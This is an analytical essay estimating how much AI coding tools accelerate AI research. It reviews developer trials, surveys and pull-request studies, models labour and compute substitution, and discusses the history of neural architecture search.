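The 7.6-month lead depends less on the disputed estimates than one might expect, because the return to research, λ/β, cancels out. A tool that multiplies effort by *m* eventually multiplies efficiency by *m* to the power λ/β, and the lead in time is ln *m* divided by the growth rate of effort. Suppose efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is the guess in Epoch AI's review, while effort triples. The return to research is then 2.1, and doubling effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 4.3. Efficiency growing tenfold a year rises by that same factor in 7.6 months, so the lead is unchanged.

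How much time a tool saves a field depends on how fast research effort was already growing. A tool that doubles effort takes the field to a point it would have reached later by hiring people and buying chips, so if effort would have taken three years to double, the tool saves three years. If research effort grew more slowly in Theano's day than it does now, a framework could have saved the field more time than an equally powerful tool would today. A weak tool saves little time in either case. If effort is tripling every year, a tool that raises it by 10% saves about a month.

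The model may overstate the benefit of tools because it treats all progress as the result of research effort. If growing training budgets produced part of the measured trend, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a tool that helps only researchers would give a shorter lead.

### What a steady trend rules out

The record does count against the idea that one framework permanently raised the rate of progress by a large amount. If PyTorch had changed the yearly gain from 3 times to 6 times, efficiency after six years would have been 64 times higher than on the old path, and that would probably have shown even in data this poor. In the Jones model, a tool that arrives once and then stays the same can raise growth only temporarily, which is a reason to expect no such permanent change.

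Steady progress is compatible with a tool having provided a large one-off lead. A tool could double research effort and still leave a trend that looks steady in a few hundred noisy data points. The lack of a visible jump is therefore not enough to conclude that AI coding tools won't matter much, though it is reasonable to conclude that a coding agent which stopped improving today would not change the long-run rate of progress by much.

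The steady trend is much weaker evidence about a tool that keeps improving, because each improvement raises growth again before the effect of the last one has faded. Jones has spent much of his career studying the 2% growth trend and admits that this biases him towards pessimism. Even so, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate economic growth.

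## How much time do AI coding tools save on programming work?

Nobody seems to have timed researchers with and without Theano, but several groups have tried to measure how much time AI coding tools save. Their estimates range from a 19% slowdown to a thirteenfold saving. Some of the spread is because the tools improved a lot between early 2025 and spring 2026. The rest is mostly because the groups measured different things. A tool can greatly increase how much code a person writes but save them little time and barely increase how much software gets finished.

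### Trials with and without AI

The best-known trial found that AI slowed programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they wrote the list first, they couldn't save the easier tasks for the AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

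Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That is a task speedup of 1/1.19, or 0.84. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%, a speedup of 1.25, so they overestimated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

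The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, checking the output, waiting and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

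The slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of 2026. The developers knew their code very well, their projects averaged more than a million lines, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues thought that people starting small new projects might already be getting a large speedup. The study still shows that programmers can believe a tool is saving them time when it is slowing them down.

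*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on another METR trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the early-2025 trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

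METR considers even these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More declined to take part than before for that reason, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip ruled out AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has five two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. The six tasks take 30 hours without AI and 12 with it, a speedup of 2.5. If she leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured speedup is 1, or no time saved.

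METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, but says the bias is limited because the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks. Its pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put some people off as well. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

### Estimates from transcripts and surveys

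An easier method is to look at what people did with AI and estimate how long it would have taken them without it. METR did this for 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate, from a condensed version of each session, how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the same successful output by hand. METR then divided that estimate by the time the person had spent on the session, which it measured by adding up the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio had more than two main agents working at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

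METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became. In most of the 34 cases METR checked, the language model gave a higher estimate than a person did of how long the work would take by hand. Several staff members also estimated their own time savings for a few days, and all gave lower figures than the method did. The ten-minute windows probably miss some working time too. If someone types a request at 9:00 and then studies the result until 9:30, the method counts ten minutes instead of thirty.

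The ratios also count extra work, which people wouldn't have done without AI, at the full time it would have taken by hand. In a sample of eight pull requests from one METR staff member, three and a half were extra work, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand. Suppose this person does 32 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, a fourfold saving. About 15 of those hours are extra work. The value of the day has then risen by a factor of 2.1 (17/8) if the extra work is worth nothing, and by a factor of 4 if it is worth as much per hour as the rest.

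In a more extreme case reported by Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic says this sort of work wouldn't have happened without AI, so the fixes were probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's usual work.

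The 349 technical workers METR surveyed between February and April 2026 also reported a larger gain in speed than in value. METR asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them. Answers to the different questions were moderately correlated, which suggests that respondents had a fairly stable belief about the gain, though that belief could be wrong.

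There are several reasons to think the respondents overestimated their gains. Only about 2% of people replied to METR's cold emails, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It found public output from only two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the early-2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

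The respondents also estimated in retrospect that the gain in value in March 2025 was 1.3. That month fell in the middle of the period when Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people, many of whom may have had work better suited to AI, but the mismatch is a reason to discount the respondents' 2026 figures as well.

### Counting what developers produce

Studies of company records don't rely on faulty memories or require taking AI away from anyone. But they measure the amount of code, which is only loosely related to useful work.

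*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

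Some of that rise might have happened without AI. If everyone rushes to finish a product in March, for example, a before-and-after comparison would count the extra work as an effect of AI. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's change after adopting AI with the change in the same month among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. This lowered their main estimate to a factor of 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

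The estimate depends on the choice of comparison group. Two other standard methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18% over the whole period since adoption, and neither was clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. They also caution that the company was unusually favourable for AI, with no limits on developers' use of it, so other companies should probably expect smaller gains.

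Developers don't seem to have split their work into more pull requests to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers produced 44% more pull requests in projects started since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This fits the early-2025 trial, in which AI did badly on large, mature projects.

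The gain was smaller at Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI to its engineers in early 2026. They predicted how many pull requests adopters would have merged without the tools, based on the records of engineers who never used either one. Adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain showed no clear sign of fading over four months. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false rollout date of October 2025, before the real rollout, and found no effect.

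Microsoft's engineers already had code completion, chat and an earlier type of agent, so the 24% is the gain from adding the new agents to those tools. The gain over having no AI would presumably be larger. However, the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for a company that sells these tools. They also found that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them. That figure is harder to interpret, because a week full of meetings leaves little time for either agents or pull requests.

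*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which found that coding activity rose much more than releases, covers a broader group of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The study matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. It measured activity by the number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

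The effect shrinks at each step towards a finished product. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (versions packaged for people to use). In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps did not.

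Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and this work. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero the two are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In a simplified version of their model, output depends equally on code *C* and human effort *H*, and with an elasticity of 0.25 it equals (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). If both start at 1 and code rises to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

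The matched developers in the comparison come from a year earlier, so anything else that made people more active on GitHub in the meantime would count as an effect of AI. Releases are also a crude measure, since a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single feature.

Companies show a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzed 300 million work events, including code changes, task records and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, but the study found no statistically significant rise in completed software. The time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports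 that firms closed tasks and major features in their tracking systems at about the same rate as before, and that reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that the effect was zero, and a small gain in finished software could be hard to detect. The averages also cover whole firms, including people who rarely used the agents, which may be one reason commits rose by only 20%, compared with 180% on GitHub. Many people on GitHub also work on their own projects, where nobody has to approve a change, and Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers.

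### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies report the most striking numbers. Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

Neither figure measures time saved. If an engineer spends as long checking the AI's code as she would have spent writing it, AI can write all her code without saving her any time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, yet their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase in pull requests. Lines of code are no better as a measure, judging by the GitHub developers who wrote 17 times as many lines but put out 1.3 times as many releases. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost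 certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Anthropic's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If output is eight times the 2024 level and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024, even though engineers were typing less. Anthropic explains that its method misses some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes files that other software generated. Claude's true share is therefore probably higher than 80%.

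In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff about Mythos Preview, a model then in internal use. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the extra work that inflates measures of speed, but METR suspects that people answering such questions still think about speed. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings on overestimates. Its staff may still gain more than most people, since they know the tools well and can use new models before the public.

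Outside counts of AI's share of code are much lower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organizations, 179 of them prominent AI developers, and found traces of AI-written code in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. The same methods found nothing in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so false alarms are probably rare. But the methods can't detect code copied from an AI tool without leaving a trace, so the true share must be higher. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions by their content and estimated from code shared on GitHub that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions in the United States.

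### Comparing the measures

| What the figure measures | Who measured it | Result | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, early 2025 | Becker and colleagues | 19% more time with AI | Too low for most programmers, because the developers were experts on large, familiar projects |
| Time per task, late 2025 | METR | 18% less for returning developers, 4% less for new ones | Too low, because keen users and the most suitable tasks are missing |
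| Time saved in Claude Code sessions | METR | 1.5 to 13 times | Too high, because it leaves out work without AI and counts optional work in full |
| Self-reported gain, 349 workers | METR | 3 times for speed, 1.4 to 2 for value | Probably too high |
| Pull requests at one company | He and colleagues | 2.09 times, or 1.46 after adjustment | Too high for a typical company |
| Merged pull requests at Microsoft | Murphy-Hill and colleagues | 1.24 times | Too low for AI as a whole, since engineers already had older tools; perhaps too high because they chose whether to adopt |
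| Commits and releases on GitHub | Demirer and colleagues | 2.8 times for commits, 1.3 for releases | Too high for commits as a measure of useful work; unclear for releases |
| Code and finished work at 718 firms | Chen and Stratton | 1.3 times the lines, no significant rise in finished work | Too low for regular users, because the averages cover whole firms |
| Share of merged code at Anthropic | Anthropic | More than 80% | Too low as a share; doesn't measure time |
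| Lines merged per engineer at Anthropic | Anthropic | 8 times | Too high |
| Self-reported output at Anthropic | Anthropic | About 4 times | Probably too high |
| Pull requests with traces of AI | *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | 17% | Too low as a share; doesn't measure time |

The figures conflict less after allowing for these biases. The trials probably understate the gain, the surveys probably overstate it, and the two studies of pull requests at single companies fall in between. As a rough estimate, it would fit most of the evidence if an experienced professional in early 2026 produced 1.2 to 2 times as much useful output with AI tools as without them. People who run several agents at once on new code may gain far more. The trials and output studies end in spring 2026 at the latest, so they don't cover models released since then.

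Most of this evidence concerns ordinary software, and machine learning researchers may gain more or less from the same tools. A researcher testing a new optimizer writes a few hundred lines of new code that few others will need to maintain. AI seems to help most in conditions close to these, and the researcher can often skip the formal review that delays work at companies. An engineer who maintains the training code that a whole laboratory relies on works in conditions more like those of the developers in the early-2025 trial, and would probably save less time.

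## How much of a coding speedup reaches research as a whole?

A researcher who writes code three times faster won't finish three times as many projects, because coding takes up only part of her week and her experiments still have to run. The overall speedup depends on how much research time goes on coding and how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips, and nobody has good measurements of either.

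### Amdahl's law

The usual starting point is a rule from computer design about the limits of using many processors at once, which Amdahl (1967) discussed in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. Some parts of a program have to run in sequence, and extra processors don't speed those up. If a proportion *P* of the program can run in parallel, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *P*) as the number of processors grows, according to the lecture notes *Moore's Law*. Brooks's ceiling on the gain from better programming tools has the same form.

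Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them (40%) coding. A tool that makes coding three times faster cuts the 16 hours to 5.3, so the same week's work takes 29.3 hours. Her labour is 40/29.3, or 1.36, times as productive. If coding became instantaneous, the other 24 hours would remain, and her labour would be 1.67 times as productive.

In general, if coding takes a share *p* of her time and becomes *s* times faster, her productivity rises by a factor of

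1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A threefold speedup gives her more than half of the largest possible gain. After that, a larger share *p* would help her more than a faster tool.

### How much of research is coding?

The best evidence on how researchers divide their time comes from interviews. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work for *Automation of AI R&D*. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses matter a great deal to a project, but their descriptions suggested that these take little dedicated time.

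Their estimates of how much work a coding agent could take over varied widely. One thought that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". If that means three days out of 60, or 5%, even an instantaneous tool would raise productivity by only about 5%.

Some of the disagreement was about what counts as coding. One researcher put debugging at about 70% of coding time, but only if debugging includes everything after the program first fails to work. Another said the really hard faults give wrong results without an error message, so a tool that fixes only visible crashes would save much less time. Two also said that researchers may need to know the details of their code to understand their results. A researcher who has to study the agent's code for that reason loses some of the time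 she saved by not writing it.

With only eight people and no timing, the interviews can't give an average. Owen suggests measuring researchers' time directly, for example with screen recordings.

### Experiments still need chips

Greenblatt's rough rule accounts for scarce chips by modelling research effort as labour raised to one power, multiplied by compute raised to another. If the exponents are 0.4 for labour and 0.6 for experiment compute, and compute is fixed, the 1.36 speedup from the example becomes 1.36^0.4, or about 1.13. Instantaneous coding would raise research effort by a factor of 1.23. Even a tool that sped up all research labour threefold, including planning and interpretation, would raise it by a factor of only 1.55.

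| Share of research time affected | Labour, 3× faster | Research effort, 3× faster | Labour, instantaneous | Research effort, instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.67 | 1.23 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 1.23 | 2.5 | 1.44 |
| 100% | 3 | 1.55 | no limit | no limit |

One way to estimate the exponents is to look at what companies spend. Suppose the exponents are 0.4 for labour and 0.6 for compute, and a company spends $50 million on each. Moving $1 million from staff to compute would reduce research effort by about 0.8% through the lost labour but increase it by about 1.2% through the extra compute. The company gains by moving money until it spends 40% on staff and 60% on compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that this holds generally, so one can infer from a company's spending at least what its managers believe about the exponents. They cite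 an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. With a labour exponent of one-third, the 1.36 becomes 1.11. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, it becomes 1.19.

AI companies spend a lot on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only 9.6% of the $5 billion went to the final training of released models. The other 90% or so, about two-thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending, paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final training was also a minority of research and development compute at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%).

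The OpenAI figures come from press reports on investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. They also measure spending rather than computation. Chips probably sit idle more during experiments than during final training, because jobs fail and people stop to debug. Still, a company that spends billions of dollars on experiments presumably thinks its researchers can't do without them.

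Holding compute fixed isolates the tool's effect, because under this formula extra chips multiply research effort by the same factor with or without the tool. In practice, compute isn't fixed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

A rough estimate is that professionals produce 1.2 to 2 times as much useful output with AI tools. If that held for all research labour, research effort would rise by a factor of 1.08 to 1.32. The pace of progress would rise somewhat less if researchers duplicated some of each other's work.

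### Can labour replace experiments?

The formula with fixed exponents assumes an answer to this question by setting the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at exactly 1. When the elasticity is above 1, economists call the two inputs substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and whichever input is scarce eventually limits output.

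Labour could replace some compute if researchers thought harder about which experiments to run, but not if every idea needed a test of a fixed size. If a team's experiment queue is full for the next month, an agent that finishes the code for another experiment on Monday instead of Friday doesn't make that experiment start any sooner. When labour can't replace experiments at all and experiments already limit progress, faster coding speeds up research by almost nothing.

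The next table shows research effort for different elasticities, with compute fixed. It starts from the same 40:60 split and uses the formula (0.6 + 0.4*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *L* is the factor by which labour increases, σ is the elasticity and *r* is (σ − 1)/σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 1.36 | Labour × 3 | Labour × 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
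| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.55 | 15 |
| 2.58 | 1.14 | 1.70 | 210 |

Unless the elasticity is close to zero, it hardly matters for a coding assistant that makes researchers 1.36 times as productive. It becomes the most important factor when a system multiplies labour by 900. Two people could therefore agree that today's tools speed up research by about a tenth and still disagree completely about what would happen if AI did all the work.

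Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data covered 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies use 26% more compute per employee when its relative price falls by 10%, the elasticity is 2.6, and they are readily substituting compute for labour. If they barely respond, compute and labour are complements.

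The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. But Whitfill and Wu also considered that experiments may have to grow as the best models grow. A test that was convincing for a small model in 2018 may not be good evidence about a model with a thousand times the training compute. So they repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. Each such experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, even though calculations had become cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

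The two results can't both be right, and the data are too weak for us to choose between them. The data consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the higher estimate fell to 0.89, which is slightly on the side of complements, though the margin of error includes 1.

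Their figures for research compute are the weakest part. They had no yearly data, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training in 2024. A wrong ratio could bias the estimates only if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments per company for the whole period, even though that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure.

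Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Under the 40:60 formula, doubling researchers would multiply research effort by 1.32 and doubling compute would multiply it by 1.52, so doubling both would double it. If managers said that doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would double progress, that would be evidence that labour and compute are complements.

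Until someone does this, we can take some guidance from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a post from Epoch AI noting that inputs elsewhere in the economy often complement each other significantly. That is a reason to lean towards an elasticity below 1, but AI research may be unusual.

### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies who had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, making labour 900 times as abundant. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies.

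Most of the five expected experiments to be the main bottleneck, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Overall, they thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, but they stressed how unsure they were. One expected 60 years of progress in three years. Another expected a speedup of only 1.5 times for three years' worth of progress, but threefold for 30 years' worth. A third expected a tenfold speedup for the first three years' worth but only about threefold for ten years' worth, which would make sense if the AI copies quickly used up the improvements that need little compute.

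Under the formula in the last table, a speedup of 2 to 20 from 900 times the labour implies an elasticity between about 0.6 and slightly above 1. An elasticity of 2.58 would give a 210-fold gain, far above any of the answers, unless the copies mostly duplicated each other's work. This only compares guesses with a model, and the guesses come from five people the interviewer found through professional contacts. Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect relatively fast progress. If so, a typical researcher might give lower numbers.

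A 20-fold speedup from full automation would still be huge, but it doesn't apply to coding assistants. The workers imagined in that scenario also plan the experiments and interpret the results, and whether AI can do that work well is a separate question.

### What held researchers back after frameworks?

The historical evidence is patchy. Chips already limited the size of AlexNet in 2012. By 2024, researchers had been using automatic gradients and GPU libraries for years, but Owen's interviewees still found engineering and debugging time-consuming. One had spent at least a month programming different versions of sparse attention, a method that saves compute by having a model compare fewer pairs of words. Another dealt mostly with problems in large clusters of chips.

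If coding had taken 60% of a researcher's time and frameworks made it three times faster, its share should have fallen to a third under Amdahl's law, assuming the work stayed the same. The interviews suggest that coding remained a larger share than that for some people, probably because they used the saved time to build bigger and more complicated systems. Coding could also have started at more than 60%, but no pre-framework data exist to settle this.

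The limit also depended on the kind of research. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned the work of running them. Those who trained large models described it as a serious challenge, and one kept a painstaking spreadsheet of training jobs. At the largest companies, the next limit after coding was probably access to chips and the work of using thousands of them at once. A graduate student with a small model was more likely still limited by her own time.

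If coding agents follow the same pattern, large laboratories will soon have more experiments ready than they can run. People working on prompts, or on the software that turns a model into an agent, should keep more of the speedup. One of Forethought's interviewees said that even fine-tuning uses only a small fraction of a company's compute, and that a shortage of skilled people limits it more than a shortage of chips.

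### Why the ceiling may be too low

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same things in the same proportions. If the researcher in the 40-hour example kept coding for 16 hours, she would write three times as much code, perhaps adding automatic checks for her data or plotting measurements that she used to ignore. That week's work would have taken 72 hours at the old speed, a ratio of 1.8. As with METR's engineer, the true gain in value probably lies between the ratios for the old and new tasks, here 1.36 and 1.8.

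How much a coding speedup helps research depends on how well extra code substitutes for other work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as many complementary tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between them. If AI does a share α of the tasks in unlimited quantity and people do the rest, research output can rise by a factor of at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ is now the elasticity between tasks. If σ is zero, extra code adds nothing without more of everything else, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, which gives a ceiling of 1.67 when 40% of tasks are automated. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling is 3.7, because people have 1.67 times as much time for each remaining task and doing far more of the automated tasks multiplies output by another 2.2.

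The correction is much smaller for a threefold speedup than for unlimited coding. With Tadepalli's elasticity, the researcher's productivity rises by a factor of 1.47 instead of 1.36. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute. If we allow for scarce chips with a labour exponent of 0.4, research effort rises by a factor of 1.17 instead of 1.13.

Better use of the chips could matter more. If careful planning and fewer failed runs got 20% more out of each hour of computing, that would be like having 20% more chips, and research effort would rise by a factor of 1.2^0.6, or 1.12. This is almost as much as the gain from coding three times faster, and the two together would give 1.26. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly concludes that limited compute would slow AI research but that researchers could plausibly work around much of the problem.

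The five interviewees disagreed about how large such savings could be. When asked how much faster experiments would go without bugs, one said 5% and two said two to five times. Some of those who gave larger estimates may have counted a misguided question as a bug, even if the experiment ran perfectly. Removing ordinary coding errors saves less compute on the largest runs, because researchers usually catch those errors in small trials first.

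Faster coding would more directly help with small experiments, which interviewees said are usually limited by coding time rather than computing time. A team with a coding agent could test many more ideas at small scale before using scarce chips on the best ones. One interviewee thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would make them ten times faster, while another expected a speedup of only 5%. But some methods work only at large scale. For example, one interviewee said that training a model on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2, so a team that tested the idea only on GPT-2 might have abandoned it.

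Faster coding could also make people use computing less carefully. When an experiment takes a week to program, a researcher has good reason to first ask whether it is worth running. If an agent can program it in an hour, she may run it just to see what happens. If each hour of computing yielded 20% less as a result, that would multiply research effort by 0.87, enough to cancel the 13% gain from faster coding.

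## Can AI assistants do the parts of research that earlier tools left to people?

When an agent can program an experiment in an hour, somebody still has to decide whether the experiment is worth running. Frameworks and GPU libraries automated narrow tasks, such as deriving gradients, while people still chose the questions, designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Those who think AI will break with these precedents expect general agents to take over those jobs too. If they are right, AI could speed up all of a researcher's work instead of only the coding, though her experiments would still have to wait for chips.

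Neural architecture search is one large exception to the premise that earlier tools left design to people. It took off in 2016 and automated the design of neural networks, which had required a lot of expert knowledge. It attracted plenty of money and attention, and its record gives some idea of what to expect when a machine does the designing.

### How architecture search worked

A network's architecture is the number, size and type of its layers and the connections between them. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a small network, called the controller, to design others. One of their tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images that a network has to sort into ten classes.

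The controller designed a network one layer at a time. For each layer, it chose one of four heights and one of four widths for the filters, which are grids of weights that slide across the image, and one of four values for the number of filters. That makes 64 combinations per layer, so a 15-layer network has about 10²⁷ possible designs, even before counting the choices of which earlier layers feed into each later one.

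A program then built the network, trained it on 45,000 pictures and measured its accuracy on another 5,000, which determined the controller's score. If recent designs had averaged 90% and a new one got 93%, the program adjusted the controller to make the same choices more likely. Zoph and Le repeated this for 12,800 networks, training up to 800 at once. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that this took two weeks on 800 GPUs, or 11,200 GPU-days. That is about a thousand times as many GPU-days as the final training of AlexNet took, and the chips were newer.

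The search produced a network that got 4.47% of the test pictures wrong. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer themselves, which lowered the error rate to 3.65%, their best result. The closest comparable human design had an error rate of 3.74%, and the best human design had 3.46%.

They also searched for a new language model component to replace the LSTM. Their best model had a perplexity of 62.4, compared with the previous best of 66. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

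### Why random search was a strong rival

Zoph and Le found that their controller beat random choices from the same set of options. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested a stronger form of random search. Their program picked designs at random, trained each one briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times longer, and so on. On the language test, it could try more than 300 designs with the same amount of computing as DARTS, a leading search method.

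This random search scored 56.4 on the language test, against 55.7 for DARTS. On CIFAR-10, its average error was 3.03%, against 2.76%. A second version, which saved time by letting all the designs share one set of weights, scored 55.5 and 2.85%. These gaps are small enough to be partly luck. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the run that had scored 55.5, changing only the random numbers, they got 56.5. Their comparison also includes the old LSTM, whose score people had by then brought down to 57.3 with better training methods. That was well below the score of the component that was supposed to replace it.

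Random search did well because the menus contained few bad designs. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, trained 214 random designs from the DARTS menu, and their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Changing how a network was trained changed accuracy by more than three percentage points, far more than the choice of design did. They also tested eight search methods on five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the method's designs were less accurate than the average random design.

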